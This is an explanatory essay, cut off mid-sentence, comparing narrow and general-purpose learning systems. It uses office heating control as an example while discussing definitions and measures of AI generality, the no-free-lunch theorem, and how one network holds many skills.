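# Narrow and General-Purpose Learning Systems: What Greater Generality Requires

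## Automated tools, narrow learners and general learners

A learning system is a computer system whose behaviour comes from examples or practice, whereas an ordinary program follows instructions that somebody wrote. For decades nearly all learning systems did one job each, such as filtering spam, reading postcodes or recommending films. The large models behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude do many jobs, including translation, programming and legal research, and can take on jobs their developers never considered.

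A *single-purpose tool* is a system for one task, such as a household thermostat, whose rule somebody wrote by hand. A *narrow learner* is a single-purpose tool whose behaviour comes from data, such as a program that has learned from past records to predict a building's heat demand. A *general-purpose learner* performs many different tasks and can take on tasks that nobody built it for. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by over 100 independent experts, similarly describes general-purpose AI as performing a variety of tasks "rather than being specialised for one specific function or domain".

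### Three separate questions

Whether a system learned its behaviour or was programmed, how many tasks it covers, and whether a person checks each decision before it takes effect are separate questions, though people often confuse them. A thermostat switches a boiler on and off without supervision, but it has learned nothing and does only one task. A chatbot can explain a tax rule and find a bug in a program, yet it may only produce text that a person can use or ignore.

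| System | Source of its behaviour | Range of tasks | Who approves each decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Written rule | One | Nobody |
| Spam filter | Learned | One | Nobody |
| Heat-demand forecaster | Learned | One | The building manager who uses the forecast |
| Rule-based medical adviser | Written rules | One field | The doctor |
| Chatbot without tools | Learned | Many | The user |
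| General agent | Learned | Many | Nobody, for most steps |

*Generality* is the breadth of tasks that a system can do or learn to do, and it comes in degrees. *Autonomy* is how far a system decides and acts without a person approving each step. Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025), which argues against building machines that combine the two with top human ability, also separates them and adds a third property, intelligence, meaning competence at cognitive tasks. Aguirre does not list learning separately because he defines AI as software that learns. That definition is workable for present systems but would exclude much of what researchers called AI before about 2000. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) describes AI agents along four dimensions: autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality.

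In practice the three properties tend to occur together. Almost every system with a wide range has learned its behaviour, probably because nobody can write out rules for thousands of tasks. Range and autonomy are less closely linked, as a comparison of chatbots and agents shows. An *agent* is a system that chooses a series of actions in pursuit of a goal. Developers can build a chatbot and an agent around the same model. For the agent they add what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls scaffolding, which is code that gives the model a memory, a web browser or control of a computer, and that returns the result of each action to the model before the next one. The model's knowledge of tax law or programming stays the same, but the agent carries out actions that a chatbot would leave to the user.

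### How a system learns from data

In its simplest form, the heat-demand forecaster multiplies the number of degrees the outside air is below 18 °C by a single number, its *weight*, to get a forecast in kilowatt-hours. If the weight starts at 20 and the air is 10 degrees below 18 °C, the forecast is 200 kWh. If the building actually uses 300 kWh that day, the forecast is 100 kWh too low.

A *loss* is a score that measures such errors. A common choice is the square of the error, here 10,000. *Training* uses calculus to find which way to move the weight to lower the loss. The slope of the loss at this point is 2 × (200 − 300) × 10 = −2,000, so a larger weight would lower the loss. A step of one thousandth of the slope raises the weight from 20 to 22, which raises the forecast for the same day to 220 and lowers the loss to 6,400. In symbols, each step replaces the weight *w* with *w* − *η* ·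 d*L*/d*w*, where *L* is the loss and *η* is the step size. After enough steps over several winters of records, the weight settles near the value with the lowest average loss.

A *neural network* applies this procedure to far more weights, billions or trillions of them in the largest models. It consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by its own weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function, one whose graph is not a straight line. Without that function, the whole network would be equivalent to a single weighted sum of its inputs. Nobody assigns the units their roles, but in a network for photographs, training tends to produce early layers that detect edges and later layers that combine the edges into faces or objects.

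Language models learn in the same way from text. During *pre-training*, the network predicts the next piece of text across a very large collection of writing, and the loss is low when it gives the true continuation a high probability. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. *Post-training* then adjusts the weights using examples of good answers, or rewards for outputs that people prefer or that a checker can verify.

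A forecaster can learn from records because they contain the right answers. Control is harder because records don't show what the best boiler setting would have been at a given time. Engineers therefore often use *reinforcement learning*, in which the system tries actions, usually in a simulator, a reward scores the outcome, and training makes the better-scoring actions more likely. This produces a *policy*, the rule an agent uses to choose an action based on its observations and goal. A thermostat also has a simple policy: turn the heat on below 20 °C, turn it off above 22 °C, and otherwise leave it unchanged.

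An engineer can read that line, change 20 to 19 and say what will happen. In a learned policy, no single weight stands for the comfort limit. Aguirre calls the weights "inscrutable". Researchers can trace some of what happens inside a network, but the usual way to find out what a learned policy does on a freezing Monday is still to run it on one. Written rules are easier to inspect, but they have weaknesses too. *The Smart Buildings Challenge* (Goldfeder, Rai and colleagues, 2026) supplies four hand-written controllers as reference points for a competition in building control, and none is best everywhere. Simple on–off switching does worst. The most elaborate controller usually does best, except in hot and humid weather, where holding one comfort band around the clock beats it.

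The corresponding weakness of a learned policy is its *training distribution*, the range and mix of examples it learned from. In *Generalizing HVAC Control With Domain Randomized Reinforcement Learning*, Boitel and Zhang (2026) trained two controllers in simulation by the same basic method. (HVAC stands for heating, ventilation and air conditioning.) One trained in a single heating zone, while the other started every practice run in a new zone, with 25 properties of the walls, heat pump and low-level controls drawn afresh. Each controller's performance was then measured as a cost in euros that combined energy, discomfort and strain on the equipment. The broadly trained controller cost 8.7% more than the first in the first controller's home zone, but 51.4% less in a zone that behaved differently. The comparison used only one zone of each kind and a short, preliminary training run, so the exact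 percentages should not carry much weight, but the direction of the differences is what one would expect from how the two controllers were trained.

Language models show the same dependence. *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (Neubauer, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that one team trained further to diagnose faults in air-handling units. Its accuracy on a standard test rose from 29.5% to nearly 100%. It also worked on air-handling units outside its training data, but the team had to train it again for chillers.

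### One office building, four kinds of control

The heating of an office building makes a convenient running example, because researchers have built something like each of four versions.

The first version is a thermostat, which compares the current temperature with two limits and turns the heat on or off. It has no forecast, so on a cold morning it starts heating only after the rooms are cold.

The second version is a learned demand forecaster. It predicts how much heat the building will need tomorrow from the weather forecast, the calendar and past consumption. A manager uses the prediction to start the boiler early or to buy gas; the forecaster does not control the valves. Neubauer and colleagues find that conventional machine learning is still more widely used than language models for short-range numerical forecasts like this one, and that too few studies have tried language models on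 this task to support a firm conclusion.

Version three is a single controller that serves many buildings and many goals. Goldfeder and colleagues point out that most building controllers work well only in the building they were developed for. They are running a competition, open until January 2027, for controllers that work in other buildings too. Entrants get six simulated buildings to practise on. The organisers then run each entry in six other buildings, in five climates absent from the practice set, for 30 days with a decision every five minutes. The controller receives the floor plan and equipment list only when it starts work.

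Many goals means that the same building may need different treatment for different owners. Taboga, Veilleux and colleagues (2026), in *Building2Building*, a collection of 6,000 simulated buildings, write the goal as a formula. Leaving out some scaling constants, it is

reward = −(average squared gap between each zone's temperature and its target) − *w* × (energy used per square metre).

The reward includes only comfort when *w* is 0 and both comfort and energy when *w* is 0.5. The temperature targets can stay at 21 °C, follow the hours of occupancy or jump at random, so combining them with the two values of *w* gives six goals. In a separate trial with energy left out of the reward, the team trained one policy on shops, restaurants, small offices and medium offices, which have between 4 and 36 settings to control. On 20 buildings outside the training set, the policy did better than a standard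 hand-written controller in some and worse in others.

Another way to build version three is to have it learn how buildings behave and leave the choice of action to a separate planning step. In *Very Exciting* (2026), one pretrained model of this kind controlled 32 simulated buildings without any data from them, and did 36.9% better than a simple feedback controller. Both approaches produce a system that is more general than a thermostat but much less general than a chatbot, because it can only heat and cool.

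Version four is a general agent that manages the building. The owner tells it in ordinary language to keep people comfortable, lower the gas bill and ask before spending money. It reads the equipment manuals, the tariff and the complaints, and adjusts the temperatures. It also spots an impossible sensor reading and books an engineer.

Parts of this exist. In *Office-in-the-Loop*, Sawada, Mizuno and colleagues (2025) gave a general-purpose model sensor readings, occupants' positions and workers' reports of their own comfort in a real office, and let it choose the temperature settings with no extra training. Energy use fell by up to 47.92% and comfort rose by up to 26.36%. Those are the best cases from one office, and two of the researchers work for Mitsubishi Electric, which makes air conditioners. Neubauer and colleagues reviewed 66 studies of language models in heating and cooling, published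 between 2023 and March 2026, and found four that had reached a pilot and none with sustained operation. For now, they suggest using language models to clean up sensor names, answer operators' questions from the manuals and give advice, while conventional controllers continue to operate the valves.

The closest test of a long run without human help used a simulated wheat field. In *Toward Self-Adaptive Physical AI*, Kaushik, Tan and Yu (2026) had language-model agents decide on water and fertiliser over a 241-day season. Without training for the task, the agents did about as well as a policy trained by reinforcement learning in the same weather, and outperformed it when the researchers changed the location, soil and year. Each run took 964 calls to the model. Managing a wheat field differs from office work, though, and version four as a whole is still more of a design than a product.

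### From the General Problem Solver to large language models

In 1959 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon presented the General Problem Solver, an early attempt to build one program for many problems. It compared the present state of a problem with the goal and looked for a step that would reduce the difference. It worked on little beyond puzzles and logic exercises that somebody had first encoded by hand. The expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s were narrower, each applying hundreds of if–then rules from specialists to one field. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, was narrower still. *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that Deep Blue could not even play draughts.

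DeepMind's AlphaZero (2017) learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. It used the same learning method for all three games but needed a separately trained network for each, so a general method produced narrow players. A large language model, by contrast, can handle thousands of tasks with one set of weights, and the user picks the task by describing it.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which covers evidence from before December 2025, listed independent multi-day projects and mathematics that needs novel insight among the things general-purpose AI could not do. As of December 2026, that list is out of date. General-purpose models, working alone or in teams of agents, often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have also solved famous open problems in mathematics, though they still produce false statements.

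Many introductory pages still describe most current AI as narrow. *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* (Bergmann and Downie, 2024), which IBM updated in July 2026, applies the term narrow AI to nearly all current AI, and Business Today (2026) applied it in April to most AI systems in use. One likely reason is that these pages use only two categories, narrow AI and artificial general intelligence (AGI), so any system that falls short of AGI counts as narrow. AGI usually means a machine that matches people across more or less all cognitive tasks. IEEE's *Artificial general intelligence* describes it as a research objective and contrasts it with systems for translation, protein structure or game play.

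Business Today may well be right if one counts installed systems, given how many spam filters and fraud detectors are running. The picture is different if one counts users, since almost a billion people were using general-purpose AI when the International AI Safety Report came out. Bergmann and Downie argue that a language model such as GPT-4 can only do things close to its main task of predicting the next word, and that even a model that also handles images cannot go on to learn to drive a car. The first claim confuses the training loss with the range of tasks a model can do, because a translation, a proof and a temperature setting for an office can all be written as text. The second claim is stronger, because the weights of most deployed models stay fixed while people use them, whereas a person who learns to drive keeps the skill. That is a fair reason not to call these models AGI, but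 a system that writes software and answers legal questions still belongs in a different class from a spam filter.

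## What generality means and how it is measured

A spam filter and a model that writes software clearly differ in range, but putting a number on the difference means deciding which tasks to count and how much each one matters. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, makes this explicit. Without the finer notation, the definition is

generality of *A* = average of score(*A*, *t*) over tasks *t* drawn from *D*,

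where *A* is the system, *D* is the mix of tasks, and *A* must stay within a fixed budget of computing, memory, data and time. Suppose a heating controller scores 0.9 in offices and 0.4 in shops. If nine buildings in ten are offices, its average is 0.85. If nine in ten are shops, the same controller averages 0.45. Majumdar concludes that a claim of generality has no definite meaning until someone names the tasks, their mix, the score and the budget.

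Majumdar also proves that a tiny shift in the mix of tasks can make a system fail a definition of AGI that it previously met. This result is about a pass mark, and such a shift has little effect on generality measured by degree. If scores range from 0 to 1, moving 1% of the weight to other tasks changes the average by at most 0.01.

The main definitions of generality differ in which tasks they include and how much weight they give each one. They also differ in whether they measure the skills a system already has or its ability to learn new ones.

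### Success in every computable environment

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter made the widest choice of tasks, in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). In words, they define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formula is

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*), summed over every environment *μ* in *E*.

- Υ(*π*), read "upsilon of pi", is the universal intelligence of the agent *π*.
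- *π* is the agent's policy. It takes everything the agent has observed, done and received so far and gives a probability for each possible next action.
- *μ* is an environment. It takes the same history and gives the probabilities of the next observation and the next reward. The rewards define the goal, so a chess game and a cold office both fit the format.
- *E* is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
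- *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, a number from 0 to 1.
- *K*(*μ*) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.

The weights are necessary because *E* is infinite, and a finite total can't be divided equally among infinitely many environments. Each extra bit of description halves an environment's weight. An environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit description has a weight of about a millionth. Legg and Hutter justify this weighting by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. An agent that follows this principle will do well on average under these weights.

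Specialized programs score badly on Legg and Hutter's measure. A program that plays a 20-bit game perfectly and gets no reward anywhere else scores 2^(−20). An agent that gets a reward of 0.01 in one 10-bit environment scores about ten times as much. Legg and Hutter therefore rank Deep Blue below a very simple learner that keeps a table of which action has brought the most reward after each observation and usually repeats that action.

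Agents that learn quickly also tend to score higher under the formula. An agent isn't told which environment it is in, and rewards count from the first move, so one that takes a long time to work out the rules can miss much of the available reward.

It has serious problems as a measuring instrument. No program can compute *K*, so any actual score is an approximation. *K* also depends on the programming language used to describe the environments. Changing the language adds at most a constant number of bits to *K*, which Legg and Hutter expect to be small, but even ten bits can change a weight by a factor of about a thousand. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the appeal to Occam's razor altogether. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel regard AIXI, the theoretical agent that achieves the highest possible score, mainly as a benchmark for theory, since no computer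 could run it.

### Efficiency at learning new skills

François Chollet objects to most tests of AI because developers can give a system enough practice material or built-in knowledge to score highly on almost any chosen task, even if it can't handle a new one. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) therefore defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", relative to the system's priors (what it knew at the start), its experience (how much practice it had) and the generalisation difficulty (how far the test departs from the practice).

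Two controllers might end up keeping a new building equally comfortable, even though one needed a day of data from the building and the other two winters. They are equally skilled, but if they started with similar knowledge, the first is much more intelligent by Chollet's definition.

Chollet's definition is hard to apply to a large language model, because outsiders rarely know what its training data contained and so can't tell how new a task is to it. His ARC-AGI puzzles try to avoid this problem by using tasks that require little prior knowledge. His definition is also narrower in scope than Legg and Hutter's. He wants machines compared with people, with both starting from similar priors, and he describes human intelligence as general only in a limited sense.

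### Grids and grades

Neither definition is much help for classifying a product. *Levels of AGI* (Morris et al., 2023), which Legg co-wrote, proposes a grid that is meant to be easier to use. One axis is performance, or how a system compares with people at a given task. Level 0 is for systems without AI, and the levels above it are emerging (about equal to an unskilled person), competent (the 50th percentile of skilled adults), expert (the 90th), virtuoso (the 99th) and superhuman (better than everyone). The other axis is generality, the "range of tasks for which an AI system reaches a target performance threshold", and it has only two values, narrow and general. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo counts as virtuoso narrow AI, while the leading chatbots of 2023 and 2024 were emerging general AI.

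The generality and performance axes are not fully independent, because the definition of generality includes a performance threshold. A chatbot might reach an unskilled person's level on 80% of a list of tasks and an expert's level on 10%. Whether it counts as general depends on which threshold the assessor picks.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object to the two-way split because forecasting a system's effects requires knowing how general it is. They propose five grades, plus a zero for systems that can do nothing in any domain. The third column gives their ratings, and the last column applies the same grades to the office building.

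| Grade | Range | Systems they rate | Building control |
|---|---|---|---|
| G.1 | One specific task, with no transfer even to close relatives | AlphaGo | Thermostat, demand forecaster |
| G.2 | A family of closely related tasks | Waymo's self-driving car | One controller for many buildings |
| G.3 | Several domains that need different mental abilities | ChatGPT-3.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | General agent |
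| G.4 | Most domains of human mental work | None | |
| G.5 | All human mental tasks in all domains | None | |

The scale improves on the two-way grid in its middle grades, which separate a self-driving car and a controller for many buildings from a thermostat. The grid would probably put all three in the narrow column. The top grades are coarser than they need to be. ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools both get G.3, although Claude could carry out long sequences of actions on a computer and ChatGPT could only reply. The best models of late 2026 plausibly reach G.4, but the scale doesn't list the domains, so there is no agreed way to check whether a system covers most of them.

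### Scores against human abilities

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, count a system as AGI if its mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They list ten domains of ability, taken from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists built over a century from the correlations between test results. Each domain is worth 10%, and 100% means AGI.

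| Domain | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | From decoding words to composition | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | New problems that habit can't solve | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2% | 4% |
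| Long-term memory storage | Learning and keeping new information | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Fluent recall without invention | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3% | 3% |
| Total | | 27% | 57% |

The individual scores are more informative than the totals. Both models scored zero for storing new long-term memories, an ability that a person learning to drive has and a deployed model lacks. The list deliberately leaves out physical skills and specialised job knowledge, so the total doesn't predict how much work a model can take over.

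Hendrycks and colleagues published scores for these two models, and no score for a later model seems to have been published on the same scale, so the 57% is more than a year out of date. Improvements in memory or vision since then would raise the score, but improvements in mathematics would not. GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics because the standard is a well-educated adult, so even solving a famous open problem would not have added a point.

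*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to adding up the domain scores because an average lets strong domains hide weak ones. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, would give both models zero because each scored zero on memory. That seems too harsh for two models that differ so much, but an office agent's skill at algebra can't make up for forgetting every instruction overnight.

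*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes a profile of scores instead of a single total. The paper is a Google DeepMind successor to the levels grid, and Legg and Morris are again among its authors. It also has ten headings, but it adds attention, social cognition and metacognition, meaning a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking. Testers would give unpublished tasks to the AI system and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. The profile would show the percentage of people the system beats under each heading. A system below the human median on even one heading would probably struggle with some real work.

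This is still a plan, and the profiles in the paper are of hypothetical systems. Burnell and colleagues say good tests are scarce for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition. They also want to test the whole system, including any built-in tools, rather than the model alone. This suits buyers, who will use the whole system, but it means one model can have several profiles depending on the software around it.

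Whether a system counts as AGI can depend on the definition used. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, took the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many mental tasks, and checked it against five families of definition using evidence from 2024 and 2025. Only the definitions based on task performance supported the claim. Those based on psychological test profiles or learning efficiency did not, and the economic definitions could not be applied without data on how many workers AI had replaced. One person chose and scored the definitions, so another assessor might draw some of the lines differently, but the split is understandable because a system can know a great deal and still be slow to learn.

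### A common factor in model scores

A single number for generality would be easier to defend if abilities were correlated, as they are to some extent in people. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and he proposed a common factor, *g*, to explain this. This factor typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in test scores.

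Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, looked for such a factor in language models using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variation between models. For 19 models and five tests, covering general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and advanced science, this sum captured 90% of the variation. Krakauer cites earlier work by Ilić and Gignac, who found 66% across 591 models.

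Part of the 90% arises only because newer models are better at nearly everything. When Krakauer removed the upward trend over time, the share fell to 77%. The share was also lower among later models, at 77% for those released from April to September 2024, compared with 92% for those released from March 2023 to March 2024. Krakauer's explanation is that developers had all been taking the same approach, using larger networks and more data, and then began to specialise in reasoning, programming or tool use.

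In every group large enough to test, the common factor was stronger than chance would produce. The fall is less certain because each period contains only seven models with complete scores. The period after September 2024 had four models and four tests, too few for any test of significance. No analysis confirmed a second factor.

Krakauer's further claim, that models gain one skill at the expense of another, is even weaker. Krakauer bases it on the correlations that remain between tests after the common factor is subtracted, most of which are negative, with an average of −0.24. Arithmetic alone would produce nearly the same average. The five tests have almost equal weight in the common factor, so each model's remaining scores must add up to roughly zero. Five quantities that add up to zero and vary by similar amounts have an average correlation of −0.25, whether or not any trade-off exists.

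A strong common factor is also not the same as generality. If every model scored between 1% and 5% on every test, always in the same order, one factor would explain nearly all the variation even though no model did well on any test. The factor does support prediction, since a model's results on a few familiar tests are a good guide to its results on similar ones. They are a weaker guide to abilities that the five tests don't measure, such as long-term memory.

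### The no-free-lunch theorem

The measures so far assume that one system could in principle do well across a wide range of tasks. The no-free-lunch theorems, a family of results from the 1990s, seem to rule this out. David Wolpert proved the best-known version in 1996. As Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) state it in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, every learner averages exactly 50% accuracy on unseen examples across all possible yes-or-no problems, with every problem counting equally.

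Suppose the manager of the office building has to decide whether to start the boiler early, and knows three facts about the coming day: whether it is freezing, whether it is a working day and whether it is windy. These facts allow eight kinds of day. A rule assigns a yes or a no to each kind, so there are 2^8 = 256 possible rules.

The records cover six of the eight kinds of day. On those six, an early start was right exactly when the day was a freezing working day. The two missing kinds are a freezing, windy working day and a mild, windy day off. Four of the 256 rules agree with all six records, one for each way of filling in the two gaps. A sensible learner follows the pattern and guesses "yes" for the first gap and "no" for the second, while a perverse learner guesses the reverse.

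| True answers for the two unseen days | Sensible guess: yes, no | Perverse guess: no, yes |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, yes | 1 right | 1 right |
| Yes, no | 2 right | 0 right |
| No, yes | 0 right | 2 right |
| No, no | 1 right | 1 right |
| Average | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |

Any other guess also averages one correct answer out of two. This is true whatever the six recorded answers were, so it is true over all 256 rules. If every rule is equally likely, the records give no information about the days they leave out.

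The crucial assumption is that all rules are equally likely. "Early start on freezing working days" is a short rule. The alternatives add exceptions, and each exception takes three more bits because it must name one of eight kinds of day. If each extra bit halves a rule's probability, as in Legg and Hutter's weighting, the four rules have relative weights of 64 (no exceptions), 8 and 8 (one exception each) and 1 (two exceptions). The sensible guess is then right 72/81 of the time, or about 89%, and the perverse guess about 11%.

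Goldblum and colleagues argue that the problems people face are much more like the weighted case. Nearly all possible data are patternless. Of all strings of a given length, at most one in 512 has a description ten or more bits shorter than the string itself. But a trained network can act as a compressed description of a data set's labels, and for most of the real data sets Goldblum's team tried, this description was much shorter than random labels would need.

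They also found that networks are biased toward simple patterns even outside the field they were built for. They rearranged tables with no spatial structure, containing data on subjects such as advertising clicks and airline delays, into the shape of images and trained image-recognition networks on them. They could still prove limits on the error that accounted for most of the networks' actual performance. GPT-3 gave much higher probability to number sequences with short formulas, and larger versions did so more strongly. Untrained language models with random weights showed the same bias.

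Some of this structure may come from how people choose data, since they seldom collect data in which they expect no pattern. That hardly weakens the reply, because problems with expected patterns are also the ones people want a machine to solve. A program can match the method to the problem without a human expert by trying many methods and keeping the one that does best on held-back data. Such a program is itself a single learner, and Goldblum and colleagues found that the search reduces accuracy only slightly, even with many candidates.

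### The case against generality

Goldfeder and Wyder, with Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, use the theorem to reach the opposite conclusion in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026). They argue that AGI is the wrong goal for the field, starting from the claim that people, the usual example of general intelligence, are not general.

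In their account, evolution made people good at what survival required, such as moving about, seeing and planning, and people don't notice what they can't do. Their main example is Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever. He is excellent by human standards but poor by the standards of an ordinary chess program, so they conclude that even the peak of human adaptation to chess is not very high. On the levels grid, though, this is evidence about performance rather than breadth, since Carlsen learned chess as well as walking, reading and everything else an adult learns. Echolocation, which they also mention, is a better example because it is an ability that some animals have and people largely lack.

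LeCun had made the argument in public before the paper appeared. In December 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Universal intelligence in Legg and Hutter's sense means doing well across all computable environments. Hassabis meant that the brain is general because, like an idealised computer, it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data.

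Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people have neither kind of intelligence. Even if the idealised claim were true, which they doubt, real people have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. The disagreement is largely about whether those limits belong in the definition. If they don't, a very slow learner with unlimited time could count as fully general. If they do, and the tasks include everything computable, no person or machine will qualify. Neither definition can be used to distinguish real systems, such as a chatbot and a spam filter, but a graded measure over a stated set of tasks can.

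As a replacement, they propose *superhuman adaptable intelligence*, a system that can adapt to outperform people at any task people can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that people cannot do. They measure it by how quickly it acquires new skills. They argue that this is easier to assess than a definition based on performance, which requires an ever-growing list of tests.

Speed of adaptation is a sensible thing to measure, and Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that Chollet's definition is close to it. But it still requires a list of skills, because someone has to decide which new ones to time, and they leave open what makes a task useful. Raw speed also favours a system that has already been exposed to the task. A model whose training data included the answers will seem to adapt instantly, which is why Chollet corrects for priors and experience.

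### Whether the theorem favours specialists

Goldfeder and colleagues therefore recommend building the strongest possible specialists and combining them where necessary. They doubt that a system for folding both proteins and laundry could match a specialist at protein folding unless it became specialised internally. The no-free-lunch theorem gives this view very little support.

Under the theorem's assumptions, a specialist does no better than a generalist, because the 50% figure applies to every learner, including one built for a single field. The theorem also implies that a learner needs assumptions that suit its problems. A broad learner can meet that condition if its problems have something in common, such as a tendency towards simple patterns.

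The theorem also applies to learners, so it is a poor argument for replacing performance with learning. If it ruled out a system that performs well at everything, it would equally rule out one that adapts well to everything. Goldfeder and colleagues restrict their target to human tasks and useful ones, and Hendrycks and colleagues restrict theirs to what a well-educated adult can do, so the theorem doesn't rule out either. It doesn't refute Legg and Hutter's formula either, since that formula gives simple environments more weight.

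Their argument from finite resources is better. A system that divides a fixed amount of energy among more tasks has less for each. It also helps their case that, on any one task, the best possible specialist of a given size can't be worse than the best generalist of that size, because the specialist's designer could copy the generalist.

The division argument assumes, however, that effort spent on one task doesn't help with the next. Suppose that each of ten tasks takes 100 units of training, of which 90 teach skills that all ten share, such as understanding instructions, and 10 are specific to the task. Training ten specialists from scratch takes 1,000 units. Training one generalist takes 90 + 10 × 10 = 190. Someone who needs only one of the tasks should still train a specialist, which takes 100. If the tasks shared nothing, the generalist would save no training, and if learning one task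 damaged another, it would do worse than the specialists. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on related tasks together can help but point out that it can also hurt. The case for specialists therefore depends on how much the tasks share and how much they interfere with each other inside a network, neither of which the theorem covers.

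## How one network holds many skills

How well several tasks fit in one network depends first on which situations the network must distinguish. A *representation* is the way a system encodes its inputs internally, and two situations with the same encoding always get the same output. A system with one task can therefore encode any two situations identically if they call for the same answer, but a system with many tasks must keep every difference that any of them needs.

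### The differences that many tasks require

Suppose one network in the office building forecasts heat demand and decides whether to buy gas today. Demand depends on the weather, and the decision to buy depends on the price.

| Weather | Gas price | Heat demand | Buy gas today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freezing | Low | High | Usually yes |
| Freezing | High | High | Usually no |
| Mild | Low | Low | Usually yes |
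| Mild | High | Low | Usually no |

A system that only forecasts the weather needs two codes, one for each kind of weather. A system that only buys gas also needs two, one for each price. A network that does both needs four.

Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, proved a general version of this for language models. Such a model's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the *token* (a word or part of a word) that actually came next. Some of that loss is unavoidable, because even a predictor that knew the situation exactly could not always guess the next token. The rest comes from situations that the representation merges:

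lowest possible loss = unavoidable loss + average merging penalty.

The penalty for merging a group of situations is the Jensen–Shannon divergence of their next-token probabilities, which measures how far each situation's probabilities are from the group average.

Suppose gas is expensive on half of all days, and the right answer to "Buy gas today?" is "no" on 90% of expensive days and 10% of cheap ones. A network that distinguishes the two kinds of day has an unavoidable average loss of 0.47 bits on this question. A network that merges them can at best give each answer a probability of 50%, for a loss of 1 bit. The penalty for merging is therefore 0.53 bits each time the question comes up, which averages out to 0.053 bits if the question makes up a tenth of the training text and to zero if it never appears.

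A network has zero avoidable loss only if it distinguishes all situations whose next-token probabilities differ in the training text. A new task can require it to distinguish situations it had treated as the same, but never makes it safe to merge situations that an earlier task separated. The number of distinctions the network must keep therefore never falls as tasks are added.

### The generalist theorem and its conditions

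Dalla Riva also compared generalists with specialists. A network with zero avoidable loss on an equal mixture of tasks has zero avoidable loss on each task, so it matches the best possible specialist on every one. This is because the avoidable loss on the mixture is the average of the avoidable losses on the separate tasks, and since none of these can be negative, the average is zero only if they are all zero. A specialist that has merged two situations has some avoidable loss on any task that separates them, so the ideal generalist beats it on any mix of work that includes such a task.

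The theorem shows that breadth doesn't in itself reduce accuracy, but it assumes a network with enough capacity to keep all the differences. Dalla Riva proves that if no setting of the weights can keep them all, some avoidable loss will remain. The theorem also assumes that the network makes ideal use of whatever its representation contains. A real network may encode the gas price and still fail to use it when answering, and Dalla Riva gives no limit on how much loss this can add. The theorem doesn't show that ordinary training will find the ideal representation.

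Dalla Riva also models training that favours simple representations, by applying a penalty to every bit of detail that the representation keeps. Keeping two equally likely situations apart is then worthwhile only if the average merging penalty, in bits, is greater than this detail penalty. With a detail penalty of 0.01, the representation would keep the gas price if the question made up a tenth of the training text, but not if it made up a thousandth, because the average merging penalty would then be only about 0.0005 bits. Real training has no explicit detail penalty, so the result gives only a prediction, which is that general models should make most of their errors on differences that their training text rarely tests.

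Dalla Riva's experiments used very small language models, trained on texts such as *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* in several languages. One experiment used code in Lisp, a programming language full of nested brackets. Models trained on code without its brackets could not distinguish correct code from code with shuffled brackets, and scored −0.002 on a measure of how much better they predicted the correct version. The score was 0.46 when a tenth of the training code kept its brackets and 0.78 when all of it did. The training data did not label any code as correct or incorrect. The result fits the theory well, but Dalla Riva presents these models as laboratory examples and makes only tentative predictions about commercial ones.

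### Gradients that agree or conflict

The theorem describes an ideal end point. During training, all the tasks are adjusting the same weights, so a step that improves one task can help or harm another. The *gradient* of a task's loss is the list of its slopes, one for each weight. If training takes a small step to reduce the loss on task A, the loss on task B changes by approximately

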